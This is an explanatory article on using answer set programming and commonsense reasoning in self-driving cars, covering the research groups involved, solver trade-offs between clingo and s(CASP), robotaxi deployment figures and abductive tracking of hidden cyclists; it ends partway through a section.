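# Commonsense reasoning for human-centred, explainable and ethical autonomous vehicles: how the systems work and what the evidence shows

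## Why would a self-driving car need common sense?

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, is a road vehicle whose sensors and software do some or all of the work of a human driver. Most of that software is now made with machine learning, in which engineers collect a very large number of recorded examples and a training procedure adjusts a neural network until its outputs match them. A small number of researchers think this leaves out knowledge that any driver could state if asked, such as that cars stop at red lights or that a person who goes behind a van is still there. They want to add this knowledge as explicit logical rules. They say cars built this way would be easier to explain, better suited to the people around them, and more ethical.

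### The driving pipeline and the levels of automation

Engineers usually divide the driving task into four stages. Perception turns raw sensor readings into a list of the objects in the scene and their positions. Prediction estimates where the moving objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a manoeuvre and a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake. In *AUTO-DISCERN*, Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021) describe a typical set of sensors for perception: radar for cars and other large objects, ultrasonic sensors for close objects such as the kerb, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) for lane markings and road edges, GPS for the car's position, and video cameras for the whole scene.

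Some developers skip the stages and use end-to-end learning, in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Kothawade and colleagues give the example of PilotNet, from the chipmaker Nvidia, whose network learned from recorded driving to choose among seven trajectories (hold the lane, carry out the first half of a left lane change, take an exit ramp and so on) and to set how much to brake or accelerate. This design can make it harder to add rules, because a rule has to refer to named things, such as a cyclist, a lane or a red light. A staged pipeline produces a list of these along the way, but an end-to-end network may never do so.

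SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation on a six-level scale by how much of the driving a car does, regardless of how it does it. The levels are roughly as follows.

| Level | Name | Who drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | The human does everything |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The car helps with one task, as cruise control does |
| 2 | Partial automation | The car steers and accelerates while the human watches |
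| 3 | Conditional automation | The car does most tasks, with a human driver on hand to take over |
| 4 | High automation | The car does everything, but only in set circumstances, such as within a mapped area |
| 5 | Full automation | The car does everything, everywhere, and needs no human |

The gap between Levels 4 and 5 is easy to underrate because a Level 4 taxi may look finished inside its permitted area, where it can carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. A Level 5 car has no such area, so it cannot avoid the places and weather that it handles badly.

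### A cyclist disappears

Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan (2020), in *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving*, base their argument on an ordinary traffic scene. A car ahead is signalling a right turn, while a cyclist in front of it and to its right is riding straight on. As the car turns, it briefly blocks the view of the cyclist, who then reappears.

No competent driver is surprised by this. The driver assumes that the cyclist still exists, is still moving at about the same speed, and will come out from behind the car at about the place that speed implies. An object detector that treats each video frame separately has nothing to match this. It reports a cyclist, then no cyclist, then a cyclist, and nothing in its output marks the last one as the same person as the first. (Tracking software commonly bridges such gaps by extrapolating a lost object's position for a short while.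 Extrapolation alone doesn't record why the object vanished, though, or what would count as a reason to stop expecting it.)

Suchan and colleagues use the case to identify what the software needs to do. It has to fill in the missing stretch of the cyclist's path and recognise that it is the same cyclist before and after the gap. It needs default assumptions, chiefly that things still exist when nobody can see them. Its conclusions have to respect continuity, so that no cyclist jumps from one side of the road to the other. It should also be able to work through questions like "What if I pull forward now and the cyclist is just behind that bumper?", because the driver's next move depends on the answers.

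In this literature, commonsense reasoning means drawing everyday conclusions from defaults, or general knowledge that has exceptions, and withdrawing those conclusions when new facts arrive. If the car finishes its turn and the road behind it is empty, the driver stops expecting to see the cyclist and looks for another explanation, perhaps that the cyclist turned too. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic. Classical deductive logic doesn't allow it, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Kothawade and colleagues gave another example in 2021: people assume that a moving car has a driver inside unless they learn that it is a robotaxi.

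### Two research groups and what they want

Much of the work comes from two groups. Jakob Suchan at the University of Bremen and Mehul Bhatt at Örebro University in Sweden, with Srikrishna Varadarajan, developed the line of research illustrated by the hidden cyclist. Gopal Gupta's group at the University of Texas at Dallas produced AUTO-DISCERN and several later systems. Both groups favour answer set programming, a logic language for stating rules and exceptions, but they use it for rather different purposes. The Dallas group has also used Prolog, an older, related language.

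Suchan and Bhatt mainly want to use common sense to interpret what the cameras record. In *Driven by Commonsense*, Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan complain that driving research has concentrated on controlling speed and steering and has barely addressed how self-driving cars will coexist with people. They want software that can answer questions about a scene, both while the car is driving and long afterwards, when an insurer or a court needs to know what happened. The Dallas group wants to use commonsense rules to make the driving decisions. Its system, AUTO-DISCERN, takes a description of the scene and returns an action such as braking or changing lane, with the stated goal of a Level 5 car.

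The two groups also share a vocabulary, which they use loosely. In the Bremen and Örebro papers, "human-centred" means, in the technical sense, that the software describes scenes with relations people already have words for, such as *left of*, *behind*, *touching* and *during*, instead of bare coordinates. It also refers to a broader design programme that would bring in psychology and the study of human-machine interaction, with attention to the gestures and glances that drivers, cyclists and pedestrians exchange in slow city traffic. In the Dallas papers, it means something closer to "human-like", describing software that reaches its decisions the way a driver would.

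"Explainable" is the clearest of the terms. The Dallas group calls a decision explainable if the system can print the chain of rules and facts that led to it. Suchan and colleagues ask for a similar account of what happened in the scene, which a person could question later.

The vaguest term is "ethical". Suchan and colleagues tie it to public obligations, citing a German federal ministry's 20 propositions on automated driving, which cover safety, human rights, liability, transparency and privacy. Researchers in Dallas use the word more narrowly. Kimbrell (2025), in *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, associates an ethical system with making safe decisions and complying with traffic law. Kothawade and colleagues call AUTO-DISCERN "provably ethical" without defining the term or supplying a proof.

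### The case against relying on learning

Both groups accept neural networks for vision. The Dallas group goes much further and claims that too much machine learning is the reason nobody can buy a fully autonomous car. Some steps in that argument are better than others.

The group argues that human drivers recognise things by pattern matching and then decide what to do by reasoning, so software should likewise use learning to see and logic to decide. To support this, the later papers borrow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the whole driving task this way, assigning perception and map-building to System 1 and path planning and motion control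 to System 2.

That last assignment looks wrong, because keeping a car in its lane is about as reflexive as anything an experienced driver does. Kimbrell's 2025 paper has a more believable division, in which System 1 identifies objects and handles minor driving actions, and System 2 takes over when the situation is unfamiliar or dangerous. In its example, a driver stops by default for people waiting at a crosswalk. If they seem not to want to cross, the driver stays stopped, thinks, and makes sure before moving off. This is better psychology, but it supports a smaller conclusion, that rules have a place in awkward moments while most ordinary driving decisions are left to fast pattern matching, which learning is good at.

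Kothawade and colleagues also argue that learned systems fail on rare cases. A network learns a statistical approximation of its training data, so it has little to go on when something uncommon turns up. They cite the trouble that Tesla's Autopilot had with the flashing lights of police cars and fire engines, a Tesla that missed the end of its lane apparently because of a reflection on a barrier, and a piece of tape that can make a network classify a 35 speed limit as 85. Gilpin and Ilievski, who are not part of that group, give another example in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in the Traffic Domain*. In the fatal Uber crash, the lidar detected a pedestrian but the software dismissed the detection as a false alarm. They argue that collecting enough data for every such situation is unrealistic.

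This is the strongest part of the case, but nearly all of the examples are failures of perception, which the Dallas proposal leaves to machine learning. A flawless set of driving rules will still send the car through a stop sign that the vision system has labelled as something else. Kothawade and colleagues partly address this by using rules to check the inputs as well. One of their rules compares the posted limit, as reported by the camera software, with a reasonable speed for the surroundings, and takes the lower of the two. A reading of 85 in the middle of a city then does no harm, because somebody foresaw that kind of error and wrote a rule for it.

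Hand-written rules work only if people can foresee enough of the situations a car will meet. Kothawade and colleagues think that drivers use relatively few rules, and the first catalogue for their system, AUTO-DISCERN, had only 35. A rule that tells the car to brake for any object in its lane within stopping distance covers a fallen branch and a lost sofa equally well, with no training examples of either, as long as the perception system detects the object. Rules are also easy to edit when a law changes or the car moves to another country. But Gilpin and Ilievski say that the failures of autonomous vehicles cannot be enumerated, which is as much a problem for writing rules as for collecting training data. Kothawade and colleagues claim that their system will in theory never make a wrong decision if its rules and inputs are correct, but getting both right is almost the whole difficulty of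 driving.

The final step is the claim that over-reliance on learning is the main reason no Level 5 car exists. The group stated this as a belief in 2021 and again in January 2026. It would be hard to show, because no Level 5 car of any design exists, including cars that decide by rules, so there is nothing to compare. Kimbrell and colleagues themselves mention other obstacles, among them bad weather, difficult roads and disagreement over the best way to do perception.

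### What the robotaxis change

In 2021 Kothawade and colleagues cited Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, as a firm that had lowered its aim from Level 5 to Level 4. Waymo has since built a large Level 4 taxi service. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the company was operating in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026 and planned to add London and Tokyo. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator figures cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Its cars have driven more than 300 million autonomous miles in total, according to Fraga (2026) in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*.

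Baidu's Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities in China and abroad by October and driven more than 390 million autonomous kilometres, with fully driverless rides in Shenzhen and Dubai, according to the quarterly results reported in 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026). Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles in early December, but Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company had not made clear whether the figure includes miles with a human supervisor. Tesla's unsupervised total was just over one million in early September, according to James's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026). Its two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, already carries passengers in Austin and Dallas.

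So cars that rely heavily on learning do drive the public around with nobody at the wheel. That doesn't refute the Dallas claim as worded, because all of these services are Level 4. Their territory is growing quickly, and *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes additions within a single week. But it can also shrink, and Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in the middle of 2026. Waymo's remote staff also still help, and assisted cars at 161,824 stops in the third quarter, about four for every 100 rides, according to Hubbard's figures. Some of those stops may well have involved the unfamiliar situations that the Dallas group has in mind, but the count doesn't separate them from more routine problems.

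The robotaxis do weaken the suggestion that relying heavily on learning leads to a dead end. Ride counts don't measure, though, how much of a Waymo's decision-making engineers trained and how much they wrote by hand. A car with many hand-written safety checks would be poor evidence for either side.

Language models also weaken the argument. A developer no longer has to write a rule connecting a ball in the road with a child, because a model trained on enormous amounts of text has already learned that connection and many others. Kimbrell and colleagues object that such models can hallucinate, meaning that they generate false or irrelevant material, and that they lack true understanding of the situation. The objection about understanding is hard to test and becomes less persuasive as the models improve. The objection about reliability is stronger, because a car makes a great many decisions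 in an hour, a rare wrong one can kill somebody, and a fluent answer is not guaranteed to be correct.

The Dallas group has moved towards a more modest use of its rules. Kothawade and colleagues mentioned in passing that AUTO-DISCERN could cross-check the decisions of a learned system. Kimbrell makes cross-checking the main plan. A separate layer of rules checks the output of a car's existing vision software and corrects it where it conflicts with what nearby traffic is doing, without retraining the network. This proposal doesn't depend on the claim about Level 5, because a robotaxi that has driven millions of miles well can still get the colour of a traffic light wrong in a storm.

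## How does answer set programming express what a driver knows?

A programmer has to put written rules into a form that a computer can run, whether the rules control the car or only check what its cameras report. In answer set programming (ASP), the programmer writes facts and rules in any order, and a separate program, the solver, works out which sets of conclusions they justify. ASP grew out of research on non-monotonic reasoning and suits difficult search problems, as Lifschitz explained in *What Is Answer Set Programming?* (2008).

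### A green light and an ambulance

Here is a very small piece of driving knowledge.

```
green.
go :- green, not abnormal.
abnormal :- emergency_vehicle.
```

The top line is the fact that the light is green. In the other lines, the conclusion is on the left, `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". So the car goes if the light is green and nothing abnormal is happening, and an emergency vehicle counts as abnormal.

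The rule for `go` is a default rule because `not` allows exceptions. In ASP, `not abnormal` means that there is no proof of `abnormal`, which logicians call negation as failure. So the programmer doesn't have to list everything that isn't happening at the junction. The programmer can later add exceptions, such as a blocked exit or a police officer holding up a hand, as rules for `abnormal` without changing the rule for `go`.

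It is easy to see what follows from three lines. It gets harder with hundreds of rules, because whether `abnormal` lacks a proof depends on other conclusions, and some of those may depend on whether something else lacks a proof. ASP still uses the definition of an acceptable set of conclusions that Gelfond and Lifschitz gave in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* in 1988. They called such a set a stable model, and "answer set" is a later name. Several people had the idea independently. In *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming*, Lifschitz credits, among others, the philosopher Kit Fine, who called these sets "felicitous models".

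The method is to guess the whole set of conclusions, X, and then check whether the rules lead back to exactly X.

1. Delete every rule that contains `not b` for some `b` in X, because the guess has already blocked it.
2. In the rules that remain, delete the `not` conditions, because the guess satisfies them.
3. Work out everything that follows from what is left, starting from the facts. If the result is X, then X is an answer set.

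The shortened program after step 2 is the reduct. In symbols, the reduct of a program P is

P^X = { head(r) ← pos(r) : r ∈ P and neg(r) ∩ X = ∅ }

where head(r) is the conclusion of a rule r, pos(r) is its ordinary conditions, and neg(r) is the statements that have a `not` in front of them. The reduct contains no `not`, so step 3 can't branch. A program of that kind has at most one answer set, as *Diagnostic reasoning with A-Prolog* points out.

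The guess {green, go} doesn't contain `abnormal`, so step 1 deletes nothing, and step 2 reduces the default rule to `go :- green`. The reduct then yields `green` and `go`, but not `abnormal`, because the program has no fact for an emergency vehicle. The result matches the guess, so {green, go} is an answer set, and no other guess passes. The guess {green} fails because it gives the same reduct, which also yields `go`. With {green, abnormal}, step 1 deletes the rule for `go`, and the guess fails because nothing in the reduct yields `abnormal`.

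When an ambulance approaches, the perception software adds the fact `emergency_vehicle`. The guess {green, emergency_vehicle, go}, which keeps the old conclusions, fails because its reduct yields `abnormal` as well as `go`, and `abnormal` isn't in the guess. The guess {green, emergency_vehicle, abnormal} passes, because step 1 deletes the rule for `go` and the rest yields exactly those three statements. Adding one fact has removed the conclusion that the car should go, without any change to the rules.

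Every statement in an answer set is supported by at least one rule whose conditions hold, as Dreossi notes in *Bridging Deep Learning and Logic Programming for Explainability through ILP* (2025). Step 3 also rules out statements whose only support is each other. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge and each will move if the other moves. In the only answer set, neither moves, because neither has a reason to move that doesn't depend on the other moving. Gupta, Salazar and colleagues (2022) give the same kind of example in *Tutorial*, where each member of a couple will eat dinner if the other does, and under ASP neither eats.

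### No evidence of an ambulance

Negation as failure has an obvious danger in a car. If the microphones break, `emergency_vehicle` has no proof, and the car goes.

ASP therefore has another negation, written with a minus sign, for things that are known to be false. `-emergency_vehicle` needs a proof of its own, perhaps from a sensor that has swept the whole junction and found nothing. A more careful programmer could change the exception to this:

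```
abnormal :- not -emergency_vehicle.
```

The junction now counts as abnormal until an emergency vehicle has been ruled out. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the distinction with penguins. A program can conclude that a bird flies unless it is known to be a penguin, or only once that has been ruled out, and they leave the choice to the programmer, depending on how willing he or she is to jump to conclusions. Under the cautious rule, the car would sit at a green light whenever its sensors couldn't positively exclude an ambulance, which on a busy street might be most of the time. Many rules will therefore have to assume there is no exception unless one is detected, and their safety will depend on the detector.

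A programmer can combine the two negations to distinguish five grades of belief, from definitely true through unknown to definitely false. Gupta and colleagues think these grades are enough because, they argue, people don't use probabilities in daily life. They cite an experiment in which MYCIN, an early medical expert system, performed no worse after researchers replaced its continuous scale of certainty with four values.

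Object detectors, however, produce confidence scores, and someone has to decide how high a score must be for a detection to count as a fact. In one street scene that Suchan and colleagues work through, the detector is 99 per cent confident of a bus and 59 per cent confident of one of the traffic lights. Their program compares each score with a threshold before it matches a detection to a known object. If a programmer used the same method to decide whether an ambulance is present, the rules would have no record of an ambulance that scored just below the threshold, and `not emergency_vehicle` would succeed.

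### Two explanations for a lost cyclist

The traffic-light program has one answer set at a time. An ASP program can also have several, which is useful when the evidence fits more than one explanation.

The vision system keeps a track for each object, which is a record of its position over successive video frames. When the cyclist disappears behind a turning car, no detection fits the cyclist's track. This could mean either that something is hiding the cyclist or that the detector has missed a cyclist in plain view.

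```
lost(cyclist).
hidden(T) :- lost(T), not missed(T).
missed(T) :- lost(T), not hidden(T).
```

The variable T stands for any track. Each rule yields its own explanation if there is no proof of the other explanation.

If the guess contains `hidden(cyclist)` but not `missed(cyclist)`, step 1 deletes the rule for `missed`, the reduct yields `hidden(cyclist)`, and the guess passes. A guess with only `missed(cyclist)` passes for the same reason. A guess with both explanations fails because step 1 deletes both rules, so the reduct yields neither. A guess with neither fails because the reduct yields both. The program therefore has two answer sets, one for each explanation.

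Some conclusions hold whichever explanation is correct. If we add the rules `nearby(T) :- hidden(T)` and `nearby(T) :- missed(T)`, both answer sets contain `nearby(cyclist)`. A program cautiously entails a statement found in every answer set, and bravely entails one found in at least one. The car can therefore plan for a nearby cyclist even if it can't determine why it lost sight of them.

### Ruling an explanation out

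Geometry often determines whether the cyclist could be hidden. If nothing stands between the camera and the cyclist's expected position, the cyclist cannot be hidden. The programmer writes this as an integrity constraint, which is a rule with nothing on its left side.

```
covered(T) :- overlaps(T,O).
:- hidden(T), not covered(T).
```

A constraint removes every answer set in which all its conditions hold, and it adds no conclusions. If no object overlaps the cyclist's expected position in the image, `covered(cyclist)` cannot be proved. The constraint then removes the answer set with `hidden(cyclist)`, which leaves a missed detection as the only explanation. If a van overlaps that position, both explanations remain.

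*Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2019) uses a constraint of this form. It rules out one track hiding behind another unless the two overlap in the image. Their 2020 version also requires that neither object is already out of sight, so an unseen van can't be used to explain a missing cyclist.

The blank left side is shorthand for a rule that defeats itself. Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)*, write one out in full for a drone that must never be in an unsafe place:

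```
p :- drone_location(X), unsafe(X), not p.
```

Suppose the drone is somewhere unsafe. A guess that contains `p` fails because step 1 deletes the only rule that could support `p`, and a guess without `p` fails because the reduct yields `p`. No guess can pass, so no answer set has the drone somewhere unsafe.

### Ranking what remains

Pairs of rules get clumsy when there are many candidates. A choice rule lists them all at once.

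```
1 { hidden(T,O) : object(O) ; missed(T) } 1 :- lost(T).
:- hidden(T,O), not overlaps(T,O).
```

The two 1s are the smallest and largest number of items an answer set may take from the list. With a van, a bus and a tree in the scene, the choice rule produces four candidates: the cyclist is behind the van, behind the bus or behind the tree, or the detector missed the cyclist. If the van and the bus overlap the cyclist's expected position and the tree doesn't, the constraint rules out the tree and leaves three candidates.

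A driver would prefer one of these explanations. In ASP, the programmer assigns each explanation a penalty, and the solver searches for the answer set with the lowest total penalty.

```
#minimize { D,T,O : hidden(T,O), gap(T,O,D) ; 5,T : missed(T) }.
```

Here `gap` is the distance in metres between the cyclist's expected position and the middle of the object. If the van is 1 metre away and the bus 3, the penalties are 1 for the van, 3 for the bus and 5 for a missed detection, so the solver picks the van. If nothing had overlapped, the solver would have chosen the missed detection despite its penalty, because the constraint requiring overlap must hold whatever the penalties are.

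People chose the costs, which are not probabilities. When Suchan and colleagues match detections to tracks, they want the matches to be as close as possible and the program to start and end as few tracks as possible. Clingo, the solver they use, lets a programmer rank these aims and optimises the higher-ranked one first. The 2019 program gave priority to starting and ending few tracks, and the 2020 program gave priority to close matches. The order affects whether the system accepts a mediocre match or reports that one cyclist has gone and another has arrived.

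### Abduction

Deduction runs from a cause to its effect: the van is in the way, so the camera can't see the cyclist. The program above runs in the other direction, from the effect to the cause that would best explain it, and this is abduction. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, give a formal version. Start with background knowledge K, an observation Q, and a set A of assumptions that the program may make, called abducibles. An explanation is a selection E from A that meets two conditions:

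- K ∪ E ⊨ Q (the knowledge and the assumptions together imply the observation)
- K ∪ E is consistent

For the cyclist, Q is the absence of a matching detection, and A contains the four candidates from the choice rule. K contains the general knowledge that hidden objects produce no detections and that an object can be hidden only behind something that overlaps it. "Behind the tree" would account for Q, but it contradicts K, so it isn't an explanation.

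The definition does not rank the explanations that pass, so the program needs costs to choose among them. It also depends on A, which the programmer normally fixes in advance. A cyclist who has turned into a driveway and left the camera's view fits none of the four candidates, so the program will choose a wrong one, possibly at low cost. Suchan and colleagues include leaving the field of view in their list, but any such list can omit an explanation, and the solver gives no warning when it does.

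### Two ways to run the program

The definition of an answer set doesn't include a fast way to find one. Trying every guess is impractical, because just twenty statements allow about a million guesses.

Clingo, the most widely used ASP solver, first grounds the program by replacing the variables in each rule with actual objects, so one rule about any track T becomes separate rules about the cyclist, the bus and so on. It then searches for complete answer sets using methods developed for satisfiability problems, which involve finding out whether some assignment of true and false can satisfy a list of logical conditions. For the traffic-light program, it outputs {green, go}.

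*Constraint Answer Set Programming without Grounding* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2018) presents a different approach, s(CASP), which Gopal Gupta's group in Dallas helped to build. It needs a query, such as `?- go`, and works backwards from it. To prove `go`, it must prove `green`, which is a fact, and `not abnormal`. It proves `not abnormal` with a dual rule, derived in advance from the original program, that states how `abnormal` can fail. Only an emergency vehicle could make the situation abnormal, so `not abnormal` holds if `not emergency_vehicle` does. `not emergency_vehicle` holds here, so the answer is yes. s(CASP) returns this answer with a partial answer set, which contains only the statements used in the proof, and the proof itself as a justification tree. Before accepting an answer, it also checks the program's integrity constraints.

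Prolog also works backwards from a query, and it handles the ambulance correctly, but it loops forever on the lost cyclist. To prove `hidden(cyclist)` it must show that `missed(cyclist)` fails, which requires it to try to prove `hidden(cyclist)` again. If an even number of `not`s leads s(CASP) back to the statement it is trying to prove, as happens here, it assumes the statement is true and returns the answer set in which the cyclist is hidden. If the number is odd, it rejects the attempt, because the statement would depend on its own failure.

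Prolog is also weaker than s(CASP) when a negated question contains a variable. Suppose `car7` is an ambulance and the query is which X is not an emergency vehicle. Standard Prolog finds that `car7` is one and returns no, while s(CASP) returns any X other than `car7`.

| | clingo | s(CASP) | Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The whole program | A query | A query |
| Variables | Replaced before solving | Kept | Kept |
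| Result | Complete answer sets | A partial answer set and a proof | Values for the variables in the query |
| The lost cyclist's two rules | Both answer sets | One answer set at a time | Never finishes |
| Finding the best answer | Built in | The query can set a limit on cost | The programmer writes the search |

### The Dallas group's case against grounding

The group's main complaint is the size of the grounded program. Slides by Gupta, Salazar and colleagues, *Automating Common Sense Reasoning*, show one rule with two variables turning into nine rules when the program mentions three constants. In general, a rule with v variables and n possible values for each can have up to n^v versions. With 50 tracks, a rule about pairs can have up to 2,500 versions and a rule about triples up to 125,000. A good grounder produces fewer when it can leave out versions whose conditions could never hold.

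*Investigating the Grounding Bottleneck for a Large-Scale Configuration Problem* (Semmelrock and Friedrich, 2026) demonstrates the problem on a simplified industrial task, fitting electronic modules into frames and frames into racks. Clingo and similar systems handled at most 400 modules within an hour. Alpha, which grounds rules only as the search needs them and had hand-written hints about where to look, handled about 2,100. Real installations may have 30,000. One of the paper's remedies can be applied to the cyclist program, where the choice rule includes the tree as a possible hiding place and a constraint then removes it. If the rule includes only objects that overlap the cyclist, the useless versions never take up memory.

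Numbers cause a related difficulty. Grounding requires each variable to have a finite set of possible values, as *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2020) explains, but a distance or a speed can take infinitely many. Suchan and colleagues rescale such values, so an overlap of about 0.839 becomes the whole number 83921. Fine divisions of time are harder to handle. *Implementing Metric Temporal Answer Set Programming* (2026) reports that plain clingo scaled badly when all the durations in a small planning problem were multiplied by up to ten. Two of its extensions, clingcon and clingo[DL], which treat numerical conditions separately, were unaffected. Arias and colleagues built s(CASP) to keep numerical conditions as they are, so it can reason about any gap between 2 and 2.5 seconds without listing the values in between.

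Complete answer sets are another problem, according to the slides. Someone who wants a route from Boston to New York gets every route between every pair of cities, and can't pick out the one that answers the question. A small contradiction can also leave the program with no answer set. If a car reads two conflicting speed signs and a constraint allows only one limit, the program can't draw any conclusions, even about the pedestrian ahead. That would be a serious fault in a car, and it isn't clear that s(CASP) avoids it, because the 2018 system adds a check of every constraint to every query, although the slides list running constraints on demand among its features. A clingo programmer can avoid the problem by giving conflicting signs a high penalty instead of forbidding them.

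The last objection, "No query, so no justification" in the slides, is about explanation, and it goes too far. *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics* (2008) shows how to define justifications for answer sets in general, and because every statement in an answer set has a supporting rule, software can trace the support afterwards. Gupta and colleagues make the more defensible claim that such justifications are hard to produce. s(CASP) produces a justification with the answer, though not always in a convenient form. The 2018 paper prints one that is more than a hundred lines long for a question about four pieces of data.

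### The case for clingo

A street scene holds tens of objects, and a perception program can solve a small new problem for each video frame. Suchan and colleagues did this with clingo in real time on recorded street scenes, although it slowed sharply when there were many tracks. Tudor and colleagues conclude that systems like clingo "cannot scale" and are mainly good for combinatorial puzzles, which may be fair for a vast store of general knowledge. Matching detections to tracks is a combinatorial puzzle with a best answer, so it needs clingo's built-in optimisation. It also needs the complete answer set, because the system has to account for every object in the frame.

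Clingo can also extend a partly solved problem one step at a time without starting again. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) uses Clingo partly for this reason. ROADLOGIC turns a short description of a manoeuvre, such as one car overtaking another, into simulated tests for autonomous vehicles.

Speed comparisons between the two solvers need care. Arias and colleagues report that s(CASP) solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with nine discs in 5.2 seconds, while clingo took 191 seconds. But the s(CASP) program contained the standard solution method, whereas the clingo program had to search for a plan. In the same paper, s(CASP) took 1.9 seconds to place four queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, a puzzle that most people could solve by hand. Even Gupta and colleagues, who list the drawbacks of grounding, call the solvers that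 use it "extremely efficient" and admit that a search from a query may take too long or never end.

Researchers are still working to make s(CASP) faster. *An Approach to the Abstract Interpretation of Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2026) describes how to analyse a program before it runs and use the results to speed it up. For now, the best guide to s(CASP)'s speed in a moving vehicle may be the 2026 drone, which needed about one second per decision in simulation. Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues reasonably call this near real time, because the drone takes longer than that to carry out an action. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in one second.

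## How can a car reason about road users it cannot see?

A car's camera delivers many frames a second, so software that interprets the video can't spend a whole second on each decision, as the drone did. The system for hidden road users that Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan presented at a conference in 2019 solves a new logic problem for every frame. Suchan and colleagues published a longer account in *Artificial Intelligence* in October 2021, after it had circulated as a preprint in 2020. *Visual Explanation by High-Level Abduction* (Suchan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2017) described an earlier program that tracked everything in a video first, then explained and repaired the tracking errors as one huge problem, which was too slow for use on the road.

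### From pixels to facts

Three neural networks process each frame. YOLOv3 draws boxes around objects such as cars, people and traffic lights, and gives each box a type and a confidence score. The tracking rules work on these boxes. DeepLabv3+ labels areas of the picture as road, pavement, building or tree, and SCNN finds the lane markings.

The system also needs to know where each object ought to be by now. It gives every track a Kalman filter, a standard method that estimates position and speed from noisy measurements and projects them forward. The filter predicts the position and size of the track's next box, and the system compares this prediction with each box the detector has just drawn. The measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

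IoU(A, B) = area of A ∩ B / area of A ∪ B

Two identical boxes score 1, and two boxes that don't touch score 0.

Up to this point, the system is an ordinary tracker. SORT, a 2016 design that *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) calls a canonical real-time baseline, also uses a constant-speed Kalman filter and IoU. SORT then pairs boxes with tracks using the Hungarian algorithm, which quickly finds the best one-to-one matching. Suchan and colleagues use clingo for the pairing instead, so that the pairing depends on whether each match and each gap has a sensible explanation.

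### Tracking as abduction

At each time t, the system looks for a set of matches and a set of events that together account for what the camera recorded. Suchan and colleagues state the task like this:

Σ ∧ H^events ∧ [H_t^assign ∧ H_t^events] ⊨ VO_t ∧ P_t ∧ ML_t

Σ is the background knowledge about space, motion and change. H^events is the list of events the system accepted in earlier frames. The square brackets hold the new hypothesis, in which H_t^assign matches detections to tracks and H_t^events explains the matches. The right side contains the observed boxes (VO_t), the predicted boxes (P_t) and the overlap scores (ML_t). The hypothesis must also be consistent with the background knowledge and the earlier events.

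The formula is grander than the program. The boxes, predictions and scores enter the program as plain facts, so the solver doesn't have to derive them. What it has to do is find exactly one action for every track and every detection, which two choice rules require. Slightly simplified, they are:

```
1 { assign(T,D) : det(D) ; resume(T,D) : det(D) ;
    halt(T) ; end(T) ; ignore_trk(T) } 1 :- trk(T).
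1 { assign(T,D) : trk(T) ; resume(T,D) : trk(T) ;
    start(D) ; ignore_det(D) } 1 :- det(D).
```

A track can match a detection, pause, resume, end, or go unexplained. A detection can match a track, resume a paused one, start a new one, or count as noise.

Constraints then remove combinations that make no sense. To join a running track, a detection must have the same type as the track, enough confidence and enough overlap. Only a running track can halt, and only a halted track can resume or end. So when a cyclist vanishes, the program must halt the track before it can end it, and it needs an explanation for the halt.

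One motorway frame from KITTI, a standard set of driving videos, shows the kind of conflict the solver has to resolve. The detector reported 15 vehicles, and the system had ten tracks. One detection was a "truck", at 52 per cent confidence, in almost exactly the same place as a detected car. The solver can't assign the truck box to the car's track because the types differ. It must therefore start a new track for the box or, as a last resort, dismiss it as noise.

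### What stays true when nothing happens

For the explanations, the program uses the event calculus, a logic of change that goes back to Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot in the 1980s. It divides the world into events, which happen at a moment, and fluents, which are properties that can change over time. The system uses these predicates:

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `occurs_at(E,T)` | Event E happens at time T |
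| `holds_at(F,V,T)` | Fluent F has the value V at time T |
| `possVal(F,V)` | V is a value that F can take |
| `causesValue(E,F,V,T)` | If E happens at time T, F takes the value V |
| `poss(E)` | The conditions for E are met |

The important fluent here is `visibility`, which can be full, partial or none. Another, `hidden_by`, records which object is in the way. In the event calculus, a fluent keeps its value by default until an event changes it. Once the program has inferred that a cyclist is behind a van, it treats the cyclist as still there in every later frame until an event brings the cyclist out. This default means the programmer doesn't have to write a separate rule that cyclists continue to exist.

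Suchan and colleagues let the solver assume five kinds of event. An object can enter the field of view, leave it, hide behind another object or come out from behind it, and the detector can miss something in plain view. The rules for hiding look like this, again simplified, with `now` for the current frame:

```
1 { occurs_at(hides_behind(T,O), now) : trk(O) ;
    occurs_at(missing_detections(T), now) } 1 :- halt(T).
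:- occurs_at(hides_behind(T,O), now), not poss(hides_behind(T,O)).
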